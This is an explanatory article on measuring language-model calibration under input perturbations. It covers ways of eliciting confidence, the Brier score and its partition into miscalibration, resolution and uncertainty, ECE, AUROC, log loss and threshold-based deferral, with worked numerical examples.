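# Calibration Degradation in Frontier Language Models and the Brier Score as a Measure of It

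## What confidence, calibration and deferral mean

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give each of its answers a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that people read as the probability that the answer is right. Developers use confidence to decide when a system should act on an answer and when it should defer, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. Deferral works well only if confidence is accurate, so researchers score it, often with the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), and alter the inputs to see whether confidence becomes less accurate.

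Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence values. A system accepts every answer with a confidence of 90% or more and sends the rest to a person.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% | System accepts |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | Person checks |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% | Person checks |

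The 90% line is the threshold. The best place to set it depends on how much harm an error does compared with the effort of a check. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, here 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers, here 9 out of 60, or 15%. An operator who trusted the 95% figure would have expected three errors in that group. The nine that occurred are confident wrong answers that nobody checks. The person reads the other 40 answers, 28 of which were already right.

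A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In the table, the 80% and 60% rows are calibrated. The 95% row is overconfident by ten points, meaning its confidence is higher than its accuracy (underconfidence is the reverse). A common summary measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06, which looks small given that the 95% group, the only one no person sees, has three times as many errors as its confidence implies.

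Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC for the answers in the table is 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. If every 95% became 85% and nothing else changed, the model would be perfectly calibrated on these questions. Its AUROC would stay at 0.63 because the order of the answers would be the same. But no answer would reach the threshold, so coverage would drop to zero and the person would get all 100 questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a simpler example, a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated,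 but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Most researchers use "calibration" for the match between confidence and how often answers are right, and "discrimination" for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, but usage varies. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" for the ranking, while acknowledging the frequency sense.

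### Calibration belongs to groups of answers

In symbols, a model is calibrated if P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that it uses. The probability on the left is the share of answers given with confidence *p* that are right, measured over many answers. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, use the British Met Office's explanation. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecast can only be judged over "a long run of days" with the same forecast. They also reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so the forecaster had set those slightly too low.

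Likewise, one wrong answer from a model at 95% confidence is compatible with perfect calibration. Only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 can be refuted by a single case. Five answers hardly help, because if each has a true 95% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong about 23% of the time. With sixty such answers, nine or more errors would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, assuming that the errors are independent, so the table's top row is decent evidence of overconfidence.

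A group of answers can also be calibrated overall when its subgroups are not. Suppose the 20 answers at 80% were ten on geography, all right, and ten on law, of which six were right. The row as a whole is calibrated, but the law answers given at 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time. If users start asking only about law, the system's calibration gets worse even though the model treats each question exactly as before. A test of whether an altered input harms calibration should therefore use the same questions in both conditions.

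### Four ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The confidence that the model writes in reply is called its stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Other researchers ask after the model has answered. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question again with its own full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100.

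This works with any model that can write a number, but the number depends on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence in three forms: a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from certain to no idea, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If all three forms measured the same thing, they would rank the answers alike. The rank correlations between pairs of forms were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds,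 so a model that really was 90% confident should never pass, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a score of 90 or higher.

Models this small may be unusually erratic. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in two model families on 100 trivia questions. When the answers were held fixed and the request for confidence was reworded with the same meaning, the reported confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to flip 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. In a deferral system, the wording of the request would determine whether the model or a person handled those cases.

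Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88. Either score reflects how probable the words are in that context, which is not quite the probability that the answer is true. Kim and Kang showed how much the two can differ by scoring the same answers, from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after different lead-in texts. The mean score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The ranking of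 the answers by score also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76.

Models that reason at length before answering pose a further problem, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The answer's token probability is then close to its ceiling whether or not the reasoning was sound. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this saturation in a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and works around it by cutting the reasoning off at 90% of its length and making the model answer from there.

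In a third method, P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence. Its advantage over the plain token score is that it concerns the answer's correctness rather than its wording. It still requires access to token probabilities.

Agreement across samples is one measure of a model's confidence. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers have the same meaning. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.8. This method takes several times as much computation, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's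 nine errors and two of the other's eight.

Studies disagree about which method is best. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement did better in their Qwen models. They used different models and harder questions than Meyer's group, and drew ten samples per question instead of three. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two methods and P(True) on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but with 50 questions per benchmark, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

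It is more certain that the methods give different numbers for the same answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that scored 16% to 29% on a hard multiple-choice test stated confidences 25 to 60 points above their average token-probability confidence. A report that a model is "overconfident" therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers measured confidence.

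### Why studies of closed models rely on stated confidence

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers sell access through an interface but keep the weights private. Outside researchers therefore can't use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model is right. Increasingly, they can't get token probabilities either.

Anthropic has never offered token probabilities for its Claude models, according to a survey of interfaces in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The company's compatibility layer for OpenAI's software ignores requests for them, as Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page documents. Google announced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro that November. When a developer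 asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* guide restricts this feature to requests with reasoning switched off. The *Using GPT-6* guide keeps that restriction, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Token probabilities are therefore unavailable for these two models, and so is P(True), which depends on them.

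That leaves asking and sampling, and asking takes less compute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a better reason to ask: users, and the programs that act on a model's output, see only the text, so stated confidence is the kind they rely on. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 frontier models, for example, scores only stated confidence.

When a study measures confidence differently in open and closed models, a gap between the two groups could come from the models or from the method. For example, *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for open models but self-reported scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

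### Two classes of perturbation

A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to the input to see how the answer and the confidence respond. For example, the question might be "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 45 minutes. When does it arrive?" Misspelling "journey", rephrasing the question, or listing the possible answers in a different order is an answer-preserving perturbation, because the right answer is still 14:55. Deleting the 45 minutes, or adding a second timetable that gives 50, is an evidence-altering perturbation, because the input then supports a different conclusion, or none.

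Under an answer-preserving perturbation, a model's confidence should stay the same as long as its answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure of robustness, under which confidence should vary by no more than a small margin across prompts with the same meaning, counting only answers that also keep their meaning. The restriction to unchanged answers matters because typos may well make a model wrong more often. Ideally neither accuracy nor confidence would change, but if accuracy falls, confidence should fall with it. If misspellings cut the number of right answers in the 80% row of the table from 16 to 12, a model that stays at 80% confidence becomes overconfident by 20 points, while a drop to 60% would have kept it calibrated.

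An evidence-altering perturbation should change the model's confidence, in a direction that depends on the alteration. If the journey time is removed, confidence should be very low for any particular arrival time and high for "it cannot be determined". If a second source confirms the 45-minute journey time, confidence in 14:55 should rise or stay the same. If the source contradicts it, confidence in 14:55 should fall. The experimenter also has to update the answer key, because the old one would mark "it cannot be determined" wrong even when it is the right answer.

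Xia and colleagues have a related requirement, sensitivity, which concerns changes in the answer rather than the evidence. Two answers to the same question should get different confidences if their meanings differ. Most of the ten methods they tried on 11 models were robust to rewording but weak on sensitivity. Standard scores can fail to reveal this weakness. In their simulation, an estimator that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

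Some perturbations fall between the two classes. If a user adds "I'm fairly sure it arrives at 15:05", the arithmetic is the same, so confidence in 14:55 should not change. But if the model only half remembers the answer and the remark comes from someone who may know it, some change is reasonable. The size of the change should depend on how much a careful reader could properly infer from the added words.

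The distinction also affects whether deferral helps. A person or a stronger model can answer a question despite a typo that confused the original model, but they can't answer one that leaves out the journey time unless they can find the timetable.

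## What the Brier score measures, and what a rise in it shows

When typos make a model less accurate, its confidence should fall by the same amount. To measure any shortfall, many studies use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, designed for weather forecasts. The scoring systems of the time sometimes rewarded forecasters for "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score that would give them no reason to hedge.

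For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula is

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *N* is the number of answers, *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Brier's own formula, the multi-class version, covers any number of possible outcomes. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the 0.7 option is right, the multi-class score is 0.12 and the right-or-wrong score is 0.09. If another option is right, the scores are 1.32 and 0.49. With only two outcomes, the multi-class score is double the right-or-wrong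 score. Both versions are called the "Brier score", as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Studies of stated confidence usually need the right-or-wrong version, because the model gives a probability only for the answer it chose.

In the right-or-wrong version, a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, since the error is always 0.5. A model that picks at random among four options and always gives 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The random guesser thus gets a lower, and so better, score than a model that is right half the time and gives 50% confidence, which means this version doesn't measure ability. The multi-class version ranks the two as expected, with 0.75 for the guesser and 0.67 for the better model (if it spreads its other 50% evenly over the remaining options).

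### Honest confidence gets the lowest expected score

Suppose an answer has probability *q* of being right, and the model reports confidence *p*. With probability *q* the score is (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it is *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The model's report has no effect on *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the lowest expected score, and any other report adds the square of its distance from the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 0.6 or 1.0 gives 0.20.

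Some plausible scores do not reward honest confidence. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.32 when reported at 80% and a better 0.20 when reported at 100%. A model would therefore score best by claiming certainty whenever its chance of being right was above one half. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses the case *q* = 0.5, where every report has the same expected absolute error, to show that this measure is not strictly proper.

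Properness began as a way to keep human experts honest, but as Bröcker (2009) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine produces the probabilities. If a developer tunes a model's confidence to lower its expected Brier score, the score is lowest when that confidence equals the model's chance of being right.

### The three parts of the score

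The expected score includes *q*(1 − *q*) as well as the penalty for misreporting, so even honestly reported confidence scores poorly when answers are about as likely to be right as wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a partition of the score that separates these effects. His derivation was long, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives one that takes a few lines.

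Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group *k* contains a share *w*ₖ of the answers, has confidence *p*ₖ, and is right a share *a*ₖ of the time. By the same algebra as before, its mean score is (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)

Now let *A* be the overall accuracy, Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ. The mean of the squares *a*ₖ² equals *A*² plus the variance of the *a*ₖ around *A*, so the right-hand sum equals *A*(1 − *A*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *A*)². Therefore

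Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The opening example had 100 answers. Of the 60 given at 95% confidence, 51 were right, as were 16 of the 20 at 80% and 12 of the 20 at 60%. Overall accuracy is 79%, and the example's terms are as follows.

| Term | Formula | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² | Squared gap between confidence and accuracy; lower is better | 0.0060 |
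| Resolution | Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *A*)² | How far accuracy varies across confidence levels; higher is better | 0.0094 |
| Uncertainty | *A*(1 − *A*) | Variance set by overall accuracy | 0.1659 |

The Brier score is 0.0060 − 0.0094 + 0.1659 = 0.1625. Nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often the model is right. The nine confident wrong answers, each with a squared error of 0.9025, account for half the score, yet miscalibration is only 0.006. If the model had given 85% confidence instead of 95%, which would have been perfectly calibrated, those nine answers would still have had squared errors of 0.7225 each.

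Many papers call the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the terms more concretely, as differences between scores. In the example, replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group (85%, 80% and 60%) lowers the score from 0.1625 to 0.1565. That drop of 0.006 is the miscalibration term. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 79%, gives a score of 0.1659, which is the uncertainty term. Resolution is the difference between 0.1659 and 0.1565, which is how much the score improves when each answer is given its group's accuracy instead of the overall accuracy.

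The miscalibration term can be zero even when confidences are wrong, because errors can cancel within a group. The earlier group of ten geography answers (all right) and ten law answers (six right) adds nothing to miscalibration, although its confidences are 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for law. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, discusses the loss that this term misses as "grouping loss". For this group it is 0.2² = 0.04. To find it, a researcher has to split the answers by something other than confidence, such as subject or type of perturbation.

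### When accuracy falls from 90% to 70%

A model that answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and assigns each answer a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, all of which comes from the uncertainty term. If a perturbation then cuts its accuracy to 70%, its confidence might fall to 0.7 or stay at 0.9.

| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
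|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Perturbed, confidence falls | 70% | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Perturbed, confidence stays | 70% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and states 0.9 confidence in every answer, and its accuracy then falls to 70%. If its confidence also falls to 0.7, its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.21, although the model is as well calibrated as before. If its confidence stays at 0.9, the score rises to 0.25. Of that 0.16 increase, 0.12 comes from lost accuracy and 0.04 from miscalibration. A paper that reported only the rise from 0.09 to 0.25 would leave readers to assume that calibration had collapsed, although three quarters of the rise would have occurred in a perfectly calibrated model.

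A loss of resolution can also raise the score. For example, a model might assign a confidence of 0.9 to half the questions and 0.5 to the other half, and be right 90% and 50% of the time respectively. Its accuracy is 70% and its score is 0.17. If a change of format leads it to assign 0.7 to every question, with accuracy still at 70%, the score rises to 0.21. Miscalibration is also unchanged, so the score rises only because the model no longer separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

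The Brier score can even fall while calibration gets worse, so checking only for a rise can miss calibration degradation. The uncertainty term is highest at 50% accuracy, so when accuracy is already at or below that level, a further drop reduces the term. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 confidence scores 0.25. If a perturbation reduces its accuracy to 20% but its confidence only to 0.4, miscalibration rises from zero to 0.04 while uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the score improves to 0.20.

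A higher Brier score alone does not show calibration degradation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes lower scores as "meaning that the model is well calibrated", but Hoessly lists that reading among the common misconceptions and gives a medical example with simulated patients. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were ten points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking had a median of 0.168. The osteoporosis score was lower because osteoporosis was less common than smoking. About 7% of the people in the underlying data had osteoporosis, and 26% smoked.

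A low Brier score does limit miscalibration, because the square root of the score is an upper bound on calibration error, according to the same review. At a score of 0.01, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy can be at most 0.1, which is informative. The bound is much looser in the opening example, where the score of 0.1625 gives a limit of 0.40 but the actual root-mean-square gap is 0.08.

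### What to report with the score

The most useful addition is the partition, reported for both the original and the altered questions with the same grouping of confidence levels. A skill score, the signed gap, and a confidence interval for the change help to interpret it.

A skill score compares the Brier score with what a constant forecast at the base rate would get. Here the base rate is the model's overall accuracy, so

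Skill = 1 − Brier / [*A*(1 − *A*)] = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant forecast, and a negative value is worse. The opening example gets 0.02 because its confidence values, though sensibly ordered, are barely better than saying 79% every time. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) report that Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a Brier score of 0.234 on prediction-market questions resolved after the Claude models' training data ended. That is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but worse than the 0.216 for always forecasting the share of questions that resolved "yes".

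In a perturbation study, the constant reference forecast should be the accuracy in the altered condition. In the 90%-to-70% example, the model that stays at 0.9 then gets a skill score of −0.19. If the researcher kept the original 90% as the reference, the reference forecast would have the same error as the model, and the skill score would be zero. Siegert argues that the comparison should be with whatever people would use if they had no forecasts, and so favors stronger references where they are available. For a language model, that reference might be its known accuracy on each subject.

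*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that predict when a language model will fail, uses a related rescaling from 1994 because raw Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. But no such rescaling isolates calibration. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score and its skill score both combine calibration with discrimination. Skill scores also become volatile when accuracy is very high. For example, an eight-point gap between confidence and accuracy, with no resolution, gives a skill score of −0.03 at 70% accuracy and −0.33 at 98%.

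The signed gap, which Hoessly calls calibration in the large, is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one, a distinction the Brier score loses by squaring each error. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that were all 0.1 too high and forecasts that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low had the same median Brier score, 0.176, but signed gaps of 0.095 and 0, respectively. Perfect forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.166. The partition would also distinguish the two sets of flawed forecasts, since random errors mostly reduce resolution and leave the average confidence at each level about right. But the signed gap can't replace the partition, because opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the rest has a signed gap of zero and a miscalibration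 term of 0.04.

Researchers need confidence intervals because the score varies a good deal by luck. Hoessly simulated perfect forecasts of events whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 300 events, 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190, and with 1,000 events, 95% fell between 0.154 and 0.179. Much of this variation comes from which questions are in the sample and how they turn out, so a comparison on the same questions can remove part of it. The usual method is a paired bootstrap. Researchers draw questions at random with replacement, keep the original and altered version of each together, recompute the change in the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The same resamples also give intervals for the change in each term of the partition.

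A paired comparison can show a difference between two models even when the intervals around their separate scores overlap. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). The paired difference was 0.009 in favour of the older model, and its interval excluded zero.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

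The expected calibration error (ECE) is closely related to the miscalibration term, but it averages the absolute gaps, Σ *w*ₖ|*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ|, instead of their squares. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models' self-assessments, reports both for this reason. ECE is easier to read because it is the average number of points by which confidence is off. The miscalibration term gives more weight to large gaps. If 10% of answers are 20 points overconfident and the rest are perfectly calibrated, ECE is 0.02, the same as if every answer were off by two points. The miscalibration term is 0.004 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second.

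A model can get a perfect ECE by assigning every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy. The whole Brier score does not have this weakness. If the model in the opening example assigned 79% confidence to every answer instead of using three levels, its ECE would improve from 0.06 to 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.1625 to 0.1659. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a developer who optimised it alone could produce a model whose constant confidence does not help anyone choose which answers to check.

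Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher sorts answers into bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 85% confidence and gets 95% of them right, and gives the other half at 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right. In a single bin from 80% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score can be computed without bins, but splitting it into three terms requires them when confidence takes many different values, and the miscalibration term then depends on the bins chosen. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, tested this on 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature with a Brier score of 0.19. The miscalibration term was zero with one bin and grew as they added bins. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25%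 more than the actual score, because the derivation assumes that all forecasts in a bin have the same confidence. When they don't, the full decomposition has two more terms, one for the variance of confidence within the bins and one for the covariance between confidence and outcomes within them.

The discrepancy is often small in practice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of reasoning models, used ten bins and found that the sum of the three terms differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. If a model states only round numbers such as 80, 90 and 95, the researcher can group answers by the number stated, and the three terms then add up to the Brier score exactly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) offers a version without bins. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that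 never goes down.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If a perturbation raised every confidence without changing the ranking, AUROC would not change, so it can't detect that kind of calibration degradation. Its reference points are 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking, whatever the model's accuracy, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it convenient for comparing models that differ in accuracy.

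A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how differently the measures can rank the same confidence estimates. They created 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each question. An answer was right with probability one minus the difficulty. Four estimators then assigned confidence to the answers. An oracle gave 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. A difficulty-based estimator gave each answer its true probability of being right. A random estimator used a separate draw to give each answer 1 with that same probability and 0 otherwise. A constant estimator gave every answer 0.5. Xia and colleagues report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, and the miscalibration and resolution terms can be derived from their set-up.

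| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Difficulty-based | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Random 1 or 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Always saying 0.5 gets the same ECE as the oracle. AUROC ranks the random estimator above this constant, while the Brier score ranks it below. Both orderings are defensible. The answer is right two thirds of the time when the random estimator says 1 and one third of the time when it says 0, so its confidence is informative but badly miscalibrated. Replacing its 1s with 0.67 and its 0s with 0.33 would lower its Brier score to 0.22, which beats the constant. AUROC reflects how useful confidence could be after such a correction, while the Brier score reflects how useful it is as it stands. The Brier score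 therefore fits the situation of an operator who sets a threshold on uncorrected confidence.

### Chance gaps in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some miscalibration in a finite test. If 20 answers each have an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right differs from 80% by about seven points on average. For a group of *n* answers that each have probability *p* of being right, the expected squared gap is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The miscalibration term weights these squared gaps by group size, so its expected value for a perfectly calibrated model is Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of answers and the sum is over confidence levels *k*.

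For the opening example this comes to 0.0045, not far below the observed 0.0060, so the term as a whole is weak evidence of miscalibration. But almost all of the 0.0045 comes from the 80% and 60% levels, which showed no gap. Taken separately, the 95% level gives clearer evidence, because nine errors among 60 answers would be very unlikely by chance.

The upward bias grows with the number of confidence levels. If every answer has its own confidence value, each group contains one answer and its "accuracy" is 0 or 1. The miscalibration term then equals the entire Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty, however well calibrated the model is. Siegert warns that the partition becomes unreliable as the number of levels approaches the number of cases. This bias can make calibration appear to worsen in a perturbation experiment when it hasn't. If a model states 90% for nearly every clean question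 but uses a dozen different values on the altered ones, measured miscalibration will tend to rise even if real calibration is unchanged. The bias is also larger at 70% accuracy than at 90%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 instead of 0.09.

ECE has the same problem, and its bias shrinks more slowly as the number of questions grows. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the chance gaps in ECE but cuts the squared gaps to a quarter. The overall Brier score doesn't have this bias because it is a plain average over answers.

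Consistency resampling, which Silva Filho and colleagues describe for plots of confidence against accuracy, also works here. The researcher resamples the model's confidence values, simulates a right or wrong outcome for each with the probability of being right set to that confidence, and computes miscalibration on the result. Repeating this many times shows how much miscalibration chance alone produces with those confidence values and that number of questions. The observed figure is evidence of real miscalibration only if it exceeds this range. To compare two conditions, the researcher needs to do this separately for each. Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins, but it is still biased because it also fits its curve to chance fluctuations in the sample.

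### Log loss and extreme errors

The main alternative to the Brier score among proper scores is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The log loss penalty for a wrong answer is −ln(0.1) = 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The Brier penalties for the same errors are 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998. Critics object that the Brier score hardly distinguishes a model that is wrong at 99% confidence from one that is wrong at 99.9%, even though an operator relying on those figures would expect a tenth as many errors from the second.

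The objection is strong when errors are rare and harmful. Suppose a model's answers are wrong 1% of the time but its stated confidence is 99.99%, which understates its error rate a hundredfold. Compared with a calibrated 99%, this raises its expected Brier score by about 1% and its expected log loss by 65%. Hoessly describes a related case, in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so ruling the event out scores better than overstating its probability somewhat. Likewise, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right, 100% confidence has a better expected Brier score than 75%. Log loss ranks the two the other way, because the expected log loss at 100% is infinite.

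That infinity is also the main practical difficulty with log loss. As Silva Filho and colleagues note, a single case can dominate the average, and one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite. Models that write their confidence as a whole-number percentage can easily write 100. Researchers then have to cap confidence below 100%, and the result depends on the cap. A wrong answer given at 100% confidence has a log loss of 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 9.2 with a cap of 99.99%. Its Brier score is 1, and no cap is needed.

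A rise in log loss would also need to be partitioned. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Other scores use a different measure of distance in place of the Brier score's squared gap. In the example where accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and confidence stays at 0.9, log loss rises from 0.33 to 0.76. Lost accuracy accounts for 65% of that rise and miscalibration for 35%, compared with 25% for miscalibration under the Brier score.

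## Why a confident wrong answer defeats a deferral threshold

In a deferral system, the losses from errors and checks determine whether a wrong answer at 99% confidence is much worse than one at 90%. Suppose acting on a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, deferring a case incurs a loss of *d*, between 0 and 1, and the reviewer is always right. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected loss of 1 − *p* if the system accepts it and *d* if it defers. The system should therefore accept when *p* is at least 1 − *d*. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the loss from a check is a tenth of the loss from an error, *d* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

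Many operators can't express the burden of a check in the same units as the harm of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule is still optimal for them. An operator might set a maximum selective risk and accept as many answers as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. Either way, the best policy accepts answers whose probability of error is below a cut-off and, where necessary, chooses at random among answers exactly at it.

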